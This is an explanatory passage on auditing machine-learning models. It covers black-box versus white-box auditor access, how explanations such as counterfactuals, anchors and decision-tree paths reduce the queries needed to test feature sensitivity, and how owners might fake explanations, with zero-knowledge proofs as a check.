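In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. But the claim is only about source code, which reveals little about a network without the trained weights, so someone could accept it and still want auditors to have the weights.

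*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, because queries provide evidence about the specific system under audit and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position that black-box access is not sufficient. To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tools through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work at the developer's offices.

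### Explanations as a source of evidence

A model's owner can also give the auditor some internal information by attaching an explanation to every answer. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many queries this saves. The auditor knows the model's type but not its weights, and tests whether the model is sensitive to one feature, such as gender. A model is sensitive to a feature if changing that feature alone changes the output for at least one input.

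Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If at least 1% of all such pairs get different outputs, a sample of 299 has at least a 95% chance of including one that does.

One query reveals the relative weights of a linear classifier if the explanation is the closest input with a different output. The shortest path to the classifier's flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so each feature changes in proportion to its own weight. If the closest approved version of a refused applicant has 6 units more income, 8 units less debt and the same gender, the sizes of the income and debt weights are in the ratio 3 to 4, and the gender weight is zero.

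This shortcut works only if the model is linear. For the loan applicant with three "yes" answers, the closest refused applicant differs only in debt. An auditor who wrongly assumed the model was linear would conclude that income and history never matter.

Anchors are less informative. In the worst case, an anchor for a linear classifier covers only inputs whose outputs the auditor could already work out. More typical anchors helped in an experiment on census income data, where the auditor reached a lower error with less than half as many queries.

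For decision trees, the explanation is the path an input follows. The auditor looks for the feature on that path and, if it is missing, changes a different feature of the input to explore a new branch. On credit data, with a tree of 1,030 nodes, this took 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing. Part of the saving may come from a looser standard of proof, because a tree can test a feature and still give the same answer on both branches.

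All these reductions in queries also depend on an honest owner. Yadav and colleagues point out that if every answer and explanation comes from a model other than the real one, the auditor can't detect it, and they suggest having a trusted third party run the real model. An owner who gives true answers but false explanations is easier to catch, though checking the explanations can take more queries than they save. Verifying an anchor's stated precision to within one percentage point takes 18,445 queries by Hoeffding's bound, while testing the 299 random pairs takes 598.

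False counterfactuals are harder to expose. A lender could hide the role of gender by presenting, as the counterfactual, an approved applicant of the same gender who isn't the closest one. A single query would confirm the approval, but showing that a closer approved applicant exists requires a search.

Yadav and colleagues suggest using cryptography to keep the model confidential. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it, here the model's weights. ExpProof (2025) uses such proofs to show that an explanation was computed as prescribed. That would stop a lender from inventing scores, but the explanation method could still be uninformative. Both lenders could prove that their identical SHAP scores are genuine, and the applicant still couldn't tell their models apart.
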